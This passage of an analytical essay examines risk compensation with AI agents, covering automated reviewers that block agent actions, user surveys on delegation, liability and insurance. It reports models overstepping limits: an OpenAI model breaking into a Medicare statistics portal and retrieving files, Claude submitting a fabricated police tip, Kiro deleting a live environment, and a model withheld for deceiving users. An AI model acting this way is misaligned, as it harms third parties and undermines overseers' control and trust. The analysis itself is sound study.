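Seat belt laws allow a better test, because US states passed them at different times. *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior* (Cohen and Einav, 2003) compared belt use and deaths across all US jurisdictions. If belted drivers took more risks, more people outside cars should have died, since belts don't protect them, but Cohen and Einav found no significant evidence of this. *Mandatory Seatbelt Laws and Traffic Fatalities* (Anderson and colleagues, 2023) reproduced their finding that the laws reduced deaths among people in cars by 4 to 6%, then added 22 years of data. With the added data, Anderson and colleagues estimate a 5 to 9% reduction under laws that let police stop a driver just for not wearing a belt, according to FORRT's entry on the 2003 paper.

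Cohen and Einav's estimate of the lives saved by seat belts was significantly smaller than the US government's. Part of the difference could be because drivers wearing belts took slightly more risks, or because the government's estimate was too high. Riskier driving is unlikely to have cancelled out the whole benefit, since belt use reduced total deaths in their data.

#### Munich taxis and racing drivers

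The best-known evidence in Wilde's favor comes from a taxi company in Munich, which Aschenbrenner and Biehl described in *Improved Safety Through Technical Measures?* (1994). Some of the company's cabs had anti-lock brakes, which keep the wheels turning under hard braking so the driver can still steer. The rest of the cabs were otherwise the same. Over three years the fleet had 747 accidents, and the cabs with anti-lock brakes had slightly more than their share, though the difference was not statistically significant. Observers who rode as ordinary passengers found that drivers with anti-lock brakes took corners more sharply and kept to their lanes less accurately.

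The company later made drivers pay part of the cost of repairs and threatened to dismiss those with the worst records, and accidents fell. This suggests that drivers took less risk when an accident had worse consequences for them, as Wilde's theory implies. But it also means that someone else paid for much of the damage during the original study, so moral hazard may explain some of the risk drivers took then.

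*Estimating the Offsetting Effects of Driver Behavior in Response to Safety Regulation* found that Formula One drivers, who can win a race by taking slightly more risk, became more reckless as their cars became safer. The safety changes made between 1963 and 1973 left the number of driver casualties unchanged on average. The estimated response was larger when the analysis considered only changes in how likely a crash was to be fatal. A backup is a safeguard of that kind because it makes a failure less damaging but no less likely.

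*Risk homeostasis theory*, a driving-simulation study by Hoyes and colleagues, found that people overcompensated on some specific behaviors. But nobody can get hurt in a simulator, so it is a poor place to measure how much danger people will accept.

#### Partial automation

Driver-assistance systems are closer to agents because the human's remaining job is to supervise. In *Disengagement from Driving When Using Automation During a 4-Week Field Trial* (2021), Reagan and colleagues followed 20 drivers, some of whom had a car that could control its speed, following distance and lane position. After a month with that system, these drivers were more than twice as likely to show signs of disengagement, such as using a phone or taking both hands off the wheel, as they had been at the start.

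The drivers' disengagement could be compensation, complacency or both. A driver who answers a message after deciding that the car is now safe enough to do so is compensating, while one whose attention drifts without deciding this is complacent. The trial, with 20 drivers over four weeks, was much too small to show whether the disengaged drivers crashed more often.

#### How well the three claims hold up

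The road evidence supports some offset, at least for some devices. The taxi and Formula One evidence supports full offset, but the seat belt data count against it as a general rule. Wilde's idea of a fixed target level of risk looks weakest, because it can't explain why US road deaths fell from about 26 per 100,000 people in 1966 to about 10 in 2014. Wilde's supporters can reply that the target must have fallen, but nobody can observe the target directly, so that reply would protect the theory from almost any result.

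### Conditions for an offset

People compensate for a safeguard only if they know about it and have something to gain. A taxi driver feels the difference in the brakes every day and earns more by driving faster. Seat belts are just as noticeable, but they help only in a crash, and a belted driver who speeds still risks a fine, a wrecked car and a serious injury. People also have to be free to change their behavior. If a firm sets an agent's permissions, an employee can't loosen them after the firm installs a backup.

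People respond to the protection they think they have. Crane relied on limits that his token didn't have, while Railway's off-site copy can't have led him to take more risk, because he didn't know about it. Someone who relies on a safeguard that doesn't work takes the extra risk without being protected. In the example above, a user who runs 40 tasks a week because of a backup that turns out to be empty loses $400 a week to deletions instead of $80.

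### Backups and isolated environments

Many safeguards for agents meet these conditions because vendors sell them as a way to do more. A sandbox is a closed-off copy of a system in which an agent can work without reaching anything outside. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* presents sandboxing as more secure and as a way for Claude to run more autonomously, with fewer prompts. Docker, which makes software for running programs in isolation, promotes its sandboxes with the heading "You Stop Worrying About Damage" and by default runs Cursor's agent in them without approval prompts.

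Engineers also recommend risk compensation. In *Agentic Autonomy Levels*, Osmani (2026) argues that rewriting a payment system can justify more autonomy than writing documentation if the payment system has strong tests and changes are easy to undo. This is good advice as long as the tests and the undo function cover the ways the agent might fail.

Users say they give agents more freedom when safeguards are in place. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) interviewed 18 people who use agents for software work and then surveyed others. Of the 107 who answered questions about permissions, 82.2% said they were more likely to grant a request in a controlled or isolated environment, and 55.1% said they were more likely to when safeguards limited risky actions. Three of the interviewees said they paid less attention to requests when the agent was in a controlled environment.

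Not everyone responded that way to every safeguard. One interviewee relied on backups and saved versions of the code to recover from mistakes, but still questioned each deletion and preferred to carry out the justified ones personally. About 62% of respondents would not give an agent access to sensitive data in any environment.

A sandbox also protects only what is outside it. Another interviewee gave an agent access to a whole workspace and asked it to change one project, but it changed others too. A user who stops paying attention because the agent can't leave the sandbox may miss what it does there.

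#### No link between safeguards and autonomy

Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers about which safeguards they used and how much autonomy they gave their agents in 11 kinds of work, such as testing and planning. They tested 110 pairings of a kind of work with a safeguard and found no significant association in any of them. This is evidence against risk compensation, which predicts that developers with more safeguards would give their agents more autonomy.

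A real effect could still be hidden in these data. Cautious people tend to install more safeguards and give agents less freedom, which would make safeguards and freedom occur together less often. If people then give agents a little more freedom with each safeguard they install, the two tendencies could cancel out.

Another of the survey's results fits less well with the idea that users weigh each risk carefully. Differences between developers explained 27.6% of the variation in autonomy, while differences between activities explained only 2.1%. Someone who adjusted autonomy to how serious a failure would be should treat security work very differently from documentation. Wu and colleagues suggest that habit and convenience may matter more than the stakes, and that many agents reinforce this by setting permissions for a whole session or project. Such habits would also weaken risk compensation,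 because a user who doesn't adjust to how serious a failure would be won't adjust when failures become less serious.

When developers were asked what would persuade them to give agents more autonomy, though, 59% of the 175 usable answers described safeguards that would let people limit, observe or undo an agent's actions. One developer said they would allow an agent much more latitude if it could hardly cause "a large, silent failure." Unlike the 110 pairings, which describe people who already had a safeguard, these answers describe what people say they would do after getting one.

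### Automated review

Of the safeguards, automated review most openly encourages users to give agents more autonomy. A second AI model checks the agent's actions, lets the safe ones go ahead and blocks those that look dangerous. After a block, the agent usually looks for a safer way to continue and asks the user only if it gets stuck. Anthropic made its version, auto mode, the default for new Claude Code sessions on most individual and team plans from 14 August 2026. OpenAI and Cursor each offer a similar feature called Auto-review.

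Agents stop for a person far less often under automated review. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, stops for human approval about 200 times less often than under manual approval, according to Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*. In a typical 10,000 actions at OpenAI, 9,280 stay inside the sandbox and the reviewing model checks the other 720. It rejects seven of those, and three end with a question to the user. At Cursor, about 7% of chats under Auto-review are interrupted at least once, as Gomes and McPeak report in *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review*. Claude Code now works nine times longer between interruptions than it did under its previous default, according to Vorwerck (2026) in *Running auto mode in production*.

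Some users leave agents running with little supervision. Kai Zhou, an engineer at the self-driving company Nuro, told Vorwerck that he usually has three or four sessions running at once and checks on them when he needs to. He started one agent at 10 p.m. and it worked until 5 a.m. He said that only auto mode made this kind of work possible.

The same users kept tighter control where a mistake would affect other people or live systems. Zhou approves his agent's comments on colleagues' code before they go out. A manager at Garner Health, a healthcare technology company, set auto mode not to approve messages to other people. An engineer at Gusto checks each action by hand when he works on production infrastructure. Anthropic chose these customers for a promotional article, so they may be more careful than most. But if others behave similarly, users compensate selectively, holding back where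 the safeguard protects them least.

Vendors are responsible for some of the added autonomy. Paul_Boudreaux complained on Cursor's forum, in *Run mode not respected*, about a pre-ticked box that switched users to Auto-review, and the reply called the box "an intentional nudge." Users who didn't notice the change have more autonomous agents without deciding to take more risk.

#### What users had before

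Whether automated review makes a particular user safer depends on what it replaces. In Anthropic's study, paid testers caught 13.6% of 1,053 dangerous commands and let 910 through, while auto mode blocked 89% and let 116 through. A user as inattentive as the testers would have to expose their agent to nearly eight times as many dangerous commands to lose the whole benefit of switching to auto mode. For a user who had previously switched off all checks, it would take about nine times as many.

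A careful user who was catching 95% of dangerous commands by hand would let through more than twice as many after switching to Auto-review, even with the same workload. If that user also doubled their workload, more than four times as many would get through. Trębacz and colleagues offered Auto-review partly because frequent prompts were driving people to give Codex full access or to write overly broad permission rules. Automated review is a clear improvement for those people.

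Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users on business plans who adopted auto mode submitted about 25% more pull requests, which are proposed changes to a shared codebase. If harm grew in line with pull requests, total harm would be 1.25 × 2.4/6.3, or about 48% of what it was before, so the extra activity would offset only a small part of the reduction.

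That estimate depends on assumptions that may be wrong. Anthropic reported the rate among flagged sessions but not how many sessions it flagged in each mode. People may have chosen auto mode for safer work, and those who adopted it may already have been more productive. Auto mode also targets actions that are destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's environment. It does little to stop an agent from writing mediocre code, so 25% more pull requests may leave colleagues with 25% more ordinary bugs to find.

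#### Approving what the reviewer flags

People might also examine a request less critically if they think something else is checking the agent. The closest experiment is *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), in which 113 people without a software background supervised a simulated assistant through a day of errands. Seven of the assistant's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying travel insurance or reading private messages.

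One group of participants approved or denied every action. A second group had an automated reviewer, which let eight safe actions through and referred the other ten to the participant, including all seven that went too far. A third group wrote rules in advance for four kinds of action, choosing whether the assistant could always go ahead, could never go ahead or had to ask first.

| Group | Share of out-of-scope requests approved |
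|---|---|
| Approved every action by hand | 40.3% |
| Had an automated reviewer | 46.1% |
| Wrote their own rules | 66.8% |

The gap between the first two groups is small enough to be chance, at only about 1.4 standard errors even if every decision were independent. But a referral from the reviewer was a warning sign, and it did not make people noticeably more suspicious.

The third group's figure covers only requests that their rules sent back to them, not actions they had banned outright. If bans count as refusals and automatic approvals count as approvals, 60% of the out-of-scope actions still went ahead, compared with 40% in the first group. Writing rules may have made people feel that they had already dealt with the danger, though Yan's questionnaire doesn't support that explanation, because participants felt about equally in control in all three groups. Nobody had real money or messages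 at stake, and Yan later recruited extra participants for the third group alone, so assignment to groups wasn't fully random.

### Measuring the offset

No published study appears to have compared the same users' total losses before and after one of these features arrived. Vendors report harm per session or per command, but to measure the offset they would also have to count how much more people delegated.

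Anthropic made auto mode the default on most individual and team plans in August but kept it optional for large enterprise customers, at least at first. Researchers could compare the two groups before and after the change, if their use of agents had been growing at similar rates beforehand.

Suppose each group has 1,000 users who at first each delegate 20 tasks a week, with one harmful action per 1,000 tasks. Each group then has 20 harmful actions a week. After the change, enterprise users each delegate 22 tasks a week at the same rate of harm, which gives 22 harmful actions. Team users each delegate 30 tasks, but their rate of harm has dropped to 0.4 per 1,000, which gives 12.

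If team users had delegated only 22 tasks, as the enterprise users did, they would have had 8.8 harmful actions a week. The safeguard should therefore have prevented 22 − 8.8 = 13.2 harmful actions a week, but extra delegation added 12 − 8.8 = 3.2. Extra delegation thus offset 3.2/13.2, or about 24%, of the expected reduction.

The count should separate harms the reviewer is meant to stop from other harms, which serve the same purpose as pedestrian deaths in the seat belt research. If deletions fall but colleagues later discover more defects, users have taken more risk where the safeguard doesn't protect anyone. Osmani's list of useful measures includes the rate at which defects escape detection, the time between human interventions, and the amount of review per accepted change.

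A vendor could get a cleaner answer by randomly choosing which new users start with automated review and recording what they delegate over the next six months. Cursor and Anthropic already set the default for new users, so they would mainly need to leave automated review off for some of them for a while. They would have to weigh the value of the answer against the risk that those users would miss dangerous commands more often.

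## Losses that fall on other people

In most of the examples so far, users bore the losses from their own agents' failures. Often other people bear part of the loss, as PocketOS's customers did when they opened for business without their bookings. An externality is a loss that someone's choice causes for other people. Users whose agents' failures mostly hurt others may keep delegating simply because they lose little themselves.

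### Two break-even points

The user bears part of the loss from a failure, L, and other people bear the rest. In the running example, the user gains $35 from each task after paying for supervision, and a failure costs $20,000. Suppose the user bears only $5,000 of that. The user's break-even failure probability is then 35/5,000, or 1 in 143. Counting everyone's losses, it is still 35/20,000, or 1 in 571.

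| Failure rate | User's net gain per task | Others' expected loss | Net value for everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2,000 | $32.50 | $7.50 | $25.00 |
| 1 in 571 | $26.25 | $26.25 | $0 |
| 1 in 300 | $18.33 | $50.00 | −$31.67 |
| 1 in 143 | $0 | $105.00 | −$105.00 |

When the probability of a costly failure is between 1 in 571 and 1 in 143, the user is right to think that they gain on average from using the agent, but other people lose more than the user gains. In general, if others bear a share e of the loss, the user's break-even probability is 1/(1 − e) times what it would be if the user counted the whole loss. If others bear three-quarters of the loss, it is four times as high.

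Users will also supervise too little. In the earlier supervision example, a user facing a $20,000 loss did best by spending $10 a task on checking. A user who bears only $5,000 of that loss does best by stopping at $5, because another $5 would cut their own expected loss by less than $2 a task, though it would cut the total expected loss by $7.50. Failures then happen once in 2,000 tasks instead of once in 8,000.

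Users will tend to choose safeguards that protect themselves. They have good reason to back up their own files, but less reason to add an approval step for outgoing messages, since that mainly protects the recipients.

The user may later bear some of the loss. Customers can demand refunds or leave, so a firm that harms them usually bears part of the loss itself. Strangers can't take their business elsewhere, and they may not know whose agent harmed them.

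### An agent in a Medicare portal

In June 2026 OpenAI gave an experimental model a research question about government spending on medicines for skin conditions in Victoria, Australia. The model was for internal use and lacked some of the safeguards in OpenAI's public products. *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (Gibson, 2026) reports that the model had trouble finding the figures and broke into a statistics portal run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for the public health insurance scheme Medicare. It ran commands on the server, retrieved internal files and wrote files of its own. OpenAI found no evidence that it had accessed anyone's medical records.

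Services Australia had no part in deciding to use the agent, but it had to deal with the consequences. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from emails and text messages that a minister released to parliament. The breach happened on 19 June. OpenAI's security team had documented it by 12 August, after reviewing billions of training and evaluation runs, but did not email Services Australia until 10 September, 83 days after the breach. The email went to an address for public tip-offs, and staff noticed it the next afternoon. The agency's security analysts investigated overnight, and the government later set up a taskforce and a review.

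Smalley and Greig (2026) reported in *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization* that OpenAI said it had held back because it wanted to give the government a full account. The account in the email was still incomplete. OpenAI wrote that it had found no evidence of access to credentials (passwords or keys), but less than three weeks later its public statement listed credentials among the things the model had retrieved. The agency was relying on the company that had caused the breach to tell it that the breach had happened and how bad it was.

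OpenAI did bear part of the loss. It apologized for the breach and for its response in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026). It also promised money for Australia's cyber defenses and a local response task force, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI apologises for Australian government website hack, pledges to rebuild trust* (2026). But it made that offer after the prime minister had publicly called the incident unacceptable, and a small business with the same complaint would have had much less influence.

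Other developers' models broke into outside systems that summer too. TechTarget's *When AI agents go rogue* (2026) reports that OpenAI's models breached the AI platform Hugging Face, Anthropic's Claude models entered other organizations' live systems in three incidents, and a Meta model breached another company. One of the Claude incidents went undetected for months.

### A false tip in Philadelphia

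On 18 July 2026 Anthropic was testing a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, by having it invent and perform tasks on randomly chosen web pages. One page, about an unsolved murder in Philadelphia, had a form for sending tips to the police. The model filled it in, writing that it recalled "seeing someone matching the description" near the scene. The page contained no description of a suspect. Anthropic had prohibited the model from logging in, buying anything or submitting anything destructive, but had not ruled out submitting forms, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026).

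The website marked the tip as spam, so no detective received it. The police learned of it only when Anthropic told them in October, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). The police called the delay unacceptable and pointed out that unsolved cases involve real victims and grieving families.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes the impact of this and similar cases as minimal. That seems fair, since nobody read the tip. But it was also a near miss, because the police website's spam filter stopped the tip. Anthropic's instructions would have let it reach a site without a good filter.

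Both cases happened during AI developers' internal work, so they are poor evidence of how often an ordinary user's agent harms strangers. But they show how easily such harm is missed. OpenAI took weeks to notice the Medicare breach even though it keeps records of its models' runs. Users who never learn of the harm can't raise their estimate of the failure rate, so they will keep delegating as before.

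#### What the laboratories restricted

OpenAI blocked live internet access in the research environments involved and gave its models stored copies of web pages instead. It also expanded its monitoring and said the expanded system would have detected the Australian activity and alerted staff. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told Australia's parliament that the company had made incident reporting immediate, according to White, in *OpenAI outlines updated safety measures in response to Australia Medicare portal breach*.

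Anthropic turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring would "reliably catch behaviors like these." It also said it was changing its training to make such behavior less likely.

Stored pages are the stronger safeguard because a model can't send a form to the police from a copy of their website. They also make tests less realistic, which is a drawback for the developers, while outsiders get most of the benefit. But the restrictions cover the companies' own research, not customers' agents, which still need the live internet to send emails and update records.

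### Delegating because a rival does

Competition can push firms to delegate too much even when no outsider gets hurt. Suppose two firms each make a profit of $10,000 a week while keeping their agents under tight limits. Loosening those limits would cost a firm $3,000 a week more in failures than it saved in labor, but faster service would take $5,000 of weekly profit from a rival that kept its limits tight. If both firms loosened their limits, neither would gain customers and each would lose $3,000 a week.

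| | Firm B holds back | Firm B delegates widely |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm A holds back** | A: $10,000, B: $10,000 | A: $5,000, B: $12,000 |
| **Firm A delegates widely** | A: $12,000, B: $5,000 | A: $7,000, B: $7,000 |

If B holds back, A makes $12,000 by delegating widely and $10,000 by holding back. If B delegates widely, A makes $7,000 by doing the same and $5,000 by holding back. A therefore does better by delegating widely whatever B does, and the same is true for B. They end up with $7,000 each when they could have made $10,000 each by both holding back. This is a Prisoner's Dilemma, like the game that researchers used to test models' apologies.

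Let c be the net cost to a firm of delegating more, after subtracting what it saves on labor, and let g be the profit it takes from a rival that holds back. The firms face this dilemma only if c is above zero and below g. If agents save more than their failures cost, c is negative and both firms gain by delegating. If customers rarely switch, g may be smaller than c, and a firm can then hold back without ending up worse off than if it had delegated.

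Competition and externalities can also call for different remedies. Suppose wider delegation earned each of two firms an extra $1,000 a week but cost strangers $4,000. An agreement between the firms wouldn't help, because both would be content and the strangers would have no say in it.

Firms that compete for years may all manage to limit their agents' permissions, since each knows that its rivals would match any loosening. But each would have to see what permissions its rivals grant, which is much harder than seeing their prices. An enforced rule that binds every firm avoids this problem. At the UN Security Council on 23 September 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called for strong global standards on AI safeguards (Coker, 2026, *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal*). A company might ask for such standards because it wants to slow down but fears its rivals, or because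 it expects the standards to suit it.

#### Pressure on employees

Some employers have made using AI part of the job. In April 2025 Shopify's chief executive, Tobi Lütke, told staff he expected everyone to use AI and that teams would have to show why AI couldn't do the work before asking for more people. He also said AI use would become part of performance reviews. The *Financial Times* reported in February 2026 that the consulting firm Accenture was tracking some senior employees' log-ins to its AI tools and would consider their use of the tools when deciding promotions.

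Under these policies, employees decide whether to delegate, but the firm pays for a failure. An employee who clicks through an approval gets credit for using the agent, while the firm bears most of the $20,000 loss. A policy that counts log-ins also rewards people for giving the agent work they could have done faster themselves. An employee who thinks an agent is too dangerous for a task may therefore use it anyway.

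Employers can weaken this pressure by measuring finished work and letting people turn down an agent without hurting their performance reviews. It is unknown whether Shopify's or Accenture's policies have led to more failures. Their employees may mostly use AI for research and drafting, where mistakes are easy to catch.

#### What restraint costs

There is little evidence about how much it costs firms to limit their use of agents. The surveys described earlier found many firms that kept agents to limited work or withdrew them from customer service, so firms clearly can limit their use. But the surveys don't show how those firms' profits compared with their competitors'.

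A firm that holds back may lose less than its managers fear. Chen and Stratton found that coding agents can add a lot of code without clearly increasing how much work a firm finishes. If a rival's agents mostly produce code that waits for review, the rival won't take many customers from a more cautious firm.

In September 2026, OpenAI decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra because of concerns that the model deceived users, Smalley and Greig reported. It released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, so the decision didn't stop it from competing. It is unclear how many customers OpenAI lost in the meantime, and a small company might not have survived the same delay.

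### Making the user pay

Legal liability can remove the gap between the two break-even points. If the user in the running example must compensate others for their $15,000 in losses, each failure again costs the user the full $20,000, and the break-even probability returns to 1 in 571.

How well liability works depends on the rule. Under strict liability, people pay for the harm they cause however careful they were. Under a negligence rule, they pay only if they took less care than the law requires. Suppose the law requires the best level of checking, which costs $10 a task and leaves one failure in 8,000 tasks. Users who comply owe nothing for the remaining failures, although those failures still cost others about $1.88 a task. They will therefore check carefully but delegate too many minor tasks. For example, a task that brings in $1.50 after the cost of supervision is worth about $0.88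 to the user once the user's own expected losses are subtracted, but it leaves the user and others together $1 worse off.

Strict liability also corrects the number of tasks, but only if victims collect. If they recover their losses in one case out of five, the user expects to pay 5,000 + 0.2 × 15,000 = $8,000 for each failure. The break-even probability is then 1 in 229, which is still 2.5 times as high as it should be. Even one in five may be optimistic for harm to strangers. The Philadelphia police, for example, didn't know that an AI model had written the tip they received, so they couldn't have claimed anything for it.

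A claim can succeed when the facts are simple. Air Canada's chatbot gave a customer, Jake Moffatt, wrong information about bereavement fares, and in 2024 a Canadian tribunal awarded him C$812. It rejected the airline's argument that the chatbot was a separate legal entity. Medsker and Virmani (2026), in *The accountability vacuum*, note that the case had one identifiable victim, one clear cause and a tribunal able to hear it. But many agent failures have several possible culprits.

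In December 2025, Amazon's coding agent Kiro was assigned to fix a defect in a service that tracks customers' spending. It deleted the live environment and began to rebuild it, which caused a 13-hour outage for customers in mainland China. Amazon blamed user error because the engineer's permissions were too broad. But Amazon had built the agent and had also written the rule that two people must approve such changes, which had never covered agents.

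Medsker and Virmani argue that requiring human approval can shield the company from legal liability while the person who clicked takes the blame. Blaming that person would be a poor way to prevent accidents. Anthropic's paid testers approved most of the dangerous commands in its coding study, so making the person at the keyboard liable may punish the participant least able to prevent the loss. Liability reduces losses most when it falls on whoever can prevent them most easily. That may be the user when the loss comes from a stray token, but it is probably the host when the host accepts irreversible deletions from any program.

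#### People with too little to lose

Even a perfect court can't collect money that the person responsible doesn't have. In *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986), Steven Shavell argues that people who can't pay in full for the harm they might cause have too little reason to be careful, take part in risky activities too often, and have little reason to buy liability insurance.

Suppose a failure costs a small firm $5,000 and causes $15,000 of harm to other people, and the firm has only $3,000 left to pay them. The most it can lose is $8,000, so its break-even probability is 1 in 229, the same as for a firm whose victims rarely collect. If the harm to others rose to $1.5 million, the firm's calculation wouldn't change, because it would go bankrupt either way.

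Agents let very small firms do work that used to need a large staff. A two-person company can now send mass email or manage bookings for thousands of customers, so the harm it could do to people may grow much faster than the money it has to compensate them.

### Contract terms

Vendors often use contracts to pass losses on to users. Software terms commonly exclude liability for lost profits and cap what the vendor owes at roughly what the customer has paid. With a $50 monthly subscription and a cap of one year's fees, the vendor would owe at most $600 after a $20,000 failure. Apart from protecting its reputation, it would have little financial reason to spend $2 a task on a safeguard that saved users $8 a task.

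Moving the loss to users can be reasonable. They know which files matter and can decide what an agent can access, so they should have a reason to be careful. But they can't retrain the model or see how often it has deleted other customers' data. A sensible contract would make users responsible for the permissions they chose and vendors responsible for safeguards that didn't work as described. Large customers can negotiate these terms, but most others have to accept the standard ones or go elsewhere.

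A contract also can't take away the claims of people who never signed it. If a vendor's terms make the user responsible for everything, the user may have to repay what the vendor owes a third party, but the third party can still pursue the vendor. A third party with a claim against both the vendor and the user is more likely to find one who can pay.

### Insurance and moral hazard

Insurance can turn a rare loss into a regular bill. If an agent fails once in 2,000 tasks and each failure costs others $15,000, covering that harm costs an insurer an average of $7.50 a task before its expenses. A user who has to buy this cover will pay for it on every task, before anything goes wrong.

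The small firm in the last example wouldn't buy insurance voluntarily, because the policy would protect only the $3,000 the firm could otherwise lose to the victims, and that protection is worth $1.50 a task. Governments can solve this by making insurance compulsory, as many do for drivers. Victims then get paid, and a firm whose tasks aren't worth the premium stops delegating them.

Insurance can also make agents more dangerous through moral hazard, because the insurer bears the loss. Suppose a user spends $10 a task on checking the agent's work and is liable for the whole $20,000 if it fails. They then buy full cover at a price that doesn't depend on how they supervise the agent. Checking no longer saves them money, so they stop, and the failure rate rises from 1 in 8,000 to 1 in 500. The insurer's expected payout rises from $2.50 to $40 a task. An insurer that foresaw this would charge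 $40 a task, which is as much as the agent is worth to the user.

Insurers can reduce the problem by making customers pay the first part of each loss. With a $5,000 deductible, the user in this example would choose to spend $5 on checking, and failures would fall to 1 in 2,000. The insurer could do better by verifying that the user spends $10 and charging only $2.50 for full cover. Insurers would get more reliable information from permissions that software enforces and backups that the customer has restored in a test than from a record of approvals, which wouldn't prove much.

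Insurers can also estimate the failure rate better than users can. An insurer with 1,000 customers who each delegated 500 tasks would see about 250 failures if the true rate were 1 in 2,000. It could then offer lower prices for safer agents, and users would learn something from those prices that they couldn't learn from their own experience. But the losses have to be fairly independent, because an insurer can go bankrupt if most of its customers claim at once.

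In 2025 insurers at Lloyd's of London began covering some legal claims caused by underperforming AI tools, under a policy developed by the start-up Armilla. But in January 2026 Verisk, which drafts standard wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions that remove generative AI from general liability policies. An exclusion gives a firm with money to lose more reason to supervise its agents, but if the firm has no money to lose, it mostly means that victims won't be compensated.

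### The law in December 2026

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive treats software, including AI systems, as a product. It applies to products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. People can claim compensation from the maker of a defective product without proving negligence, and courts can presume a defect when technical complexity makes one excessively hard to prove. Makers can't use a contract to escape this liability.

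Only individuals can claim under the directive, and only for certain kinds of harm, such as injury, damage to property and the loss of data they don't use for work. Someone whose family photos an agent destroyed might have a case, but a car rental firm that lost its bookings or a government agency with a breached portal wouldn't. The directive also holds the maker liable, so it does little to discourage businesses from giving a sound product reckless permissions. The EU has withdrawn a proposal for a separate directive meant to make claims over AI easier.

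The US Federal Trade Commission confirmed in October 2026 that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible violations of consumer protection law, CBS News reported. The commission can act against unfair practices, which the law defines as those that cause substantial injury to consumers, when consumers can't reasonably avoid the injury and the benefits don't outweigh it. This definition is close to the test for a harmful externality. The investigation may not lead to any action, and it focuses on two AI developers rather than the many firms that use their agents.

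Australia's government plans to introduce an AI safety law in 2027, according to Information Age. After the Medicare breach, the prime minister asked for advice on whether anyone had committed an offense. Privacy commissioner Carly Kind suggested that AI companies already had more obligations than they realized. She told an online event that they had largely ignored how existing cybersecurity rules applied to them. New rules on reporting could still help, because under the existing ones, Services Australia didn't learn of the breach for 83 days.

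## Whether reasonable individual choices add up to too much risk

Liability and insurance can make users pay for the harm their agents do to other people. But users who paid for all of it could still end up running more risk than they would have chosen together, for example if one fault hit everyone's agents on the same day. The argument that this will happen has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Continuing to delegate pays for each user.
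2. As agents gain autonomy, their worst losses grow faster than their benefits.
3. Agents' failures are correlated, so they tend to strike many users at once because they share a cause.
4. Severe failures are too rare or too well hidden to correct people's behavior in time.
5. The total risk is therefore greater than users would choose if they decided together.

Reasonable individual choices add up to too much risk only if there is a gap between what each user counts and what everyone loses. If users knew the odds and bore their own losses, the total could be large and still be what they all wanted, just as a country may accept more road accidents when more people choose to drive. Losses that fall on outsiders create this gap, and so does the pressure to match a rival's agents. Correlated failures can create it even if only users are hurt.

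### Does continuing pay for each user?

In the running example, delegating a task is worth $25 on average, and one task in 2,000 ends in a $20,000 failure. A user who keeps delegating should expect such a failure eventually. If the tasks are independent and each fails with probability p, the chance of at least one failure in n tasks is 1 − (1 − p)^n. For 2,000 tasks, that is 1 − 0.9995^2,000, or 63%.

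| Tasks delegated | Chance of at least one failure | Average net gain |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5% | $2,500 |
| 500 | 22% | $12,500 |
| 2,000 | 63% | $50,000 |
| 10,000 | 99.3% | $250,000 |

Someone who delegates ten tasks a week takes nearly four years to reach 2,000. A firm with 20 agents that each do ten tasks a day reaches that number in ten days, so it should treat these failures as a regular expense.

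Delegating often is not in itself a reason to stop, because the average gain in the last column already includes the failures. But a heavy user needs to be able to survive a failure.

#### A positive average and a shrinking firm

Suppose a small firm lets agents run most of its business. Each month it has a 99% chance of growing by 2% and a 1% chance of a disaster that destroys 90% of its value. The average monthly change is 0.99 × 2% − 0.01 × 90% = +1.08%, which looks like a good bet.

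Over the long run, though, the firm will almost certainly shrink. Its gains and losses multiply, because each month's percentage applies to whatever the earlier months left. A good month multiplies the firm's value by 1.02 and a disaster multiplies it by 0.1. Logarithms turn multiplication into addition, so the average logarithm gives the long-run growth rate:

0.99 × ln(1.02) + 0.01 × ln(0.1) = 0.0196 − 0.0230 = −0.0034

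The firm shrinks by about 0.34% a month because recovering from a 90% loss takes about 116 months of 2% growth, and a disaster comes once every 100 months on average.

If many such firms all start at the same size, their fortunes after 100 months look like this:

| Disasters in 100 months | Share of firms | Value compared with the start |
|---|---|---|
| None | 37% | 7.2 times |
| One | 37% | 0.71 times |
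| Two or more | 26% | 0.07 times or less |

On average, the firms are 2.9 times their original size, although 63% of them have shrunk. Firms that never had a disaster account for nearly all of that average.

Continuing unchanged is therefore a mistake for a firm that could lose most of its value, even if its average gain is positive. Risking less may suit it better than quitting. If the firm exposed only half of its business to the agents, it would gain 1% in a good month and lose 45% in a disaster. Its average gain would halve to 0.54% a month, but its long-run growth would rise from −0.34% to about +0.39%.

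A large company can absorb an occasional $20,000 loss, and a small one can insure against it. So the first premise holds for users who gain on average and can either absorb their worst loss or insure against it. Insurance is affordable only if the insurer's customers don't all claim at once.

### Do the worst losses outgrow the benefits?

Suppose wider permissions double the benefit of each task, after supervision costs, from $35 to $70. They also let the agent reach ten databases instead of one, so the worst loss rises from $20,000 to $200,000. The break-even failure probability falls from 1 in 571 to 1 in 2,857. If the agent still fails once in 2,000 tasks, the user loses an average of $30 a task.

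People probably grant the most useful access first, so each later permission adds less benefit but still exposes everything in the system it opens. In an extreme case, Crane wanted a token only for managing web domains, but it also had authority over his database, which exposed the whole database without benefiting him. No published study appears to have measured how losses grow with autonomy across many users, so this premise rests on reasoning and a few incidents.

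#### Longer tasks

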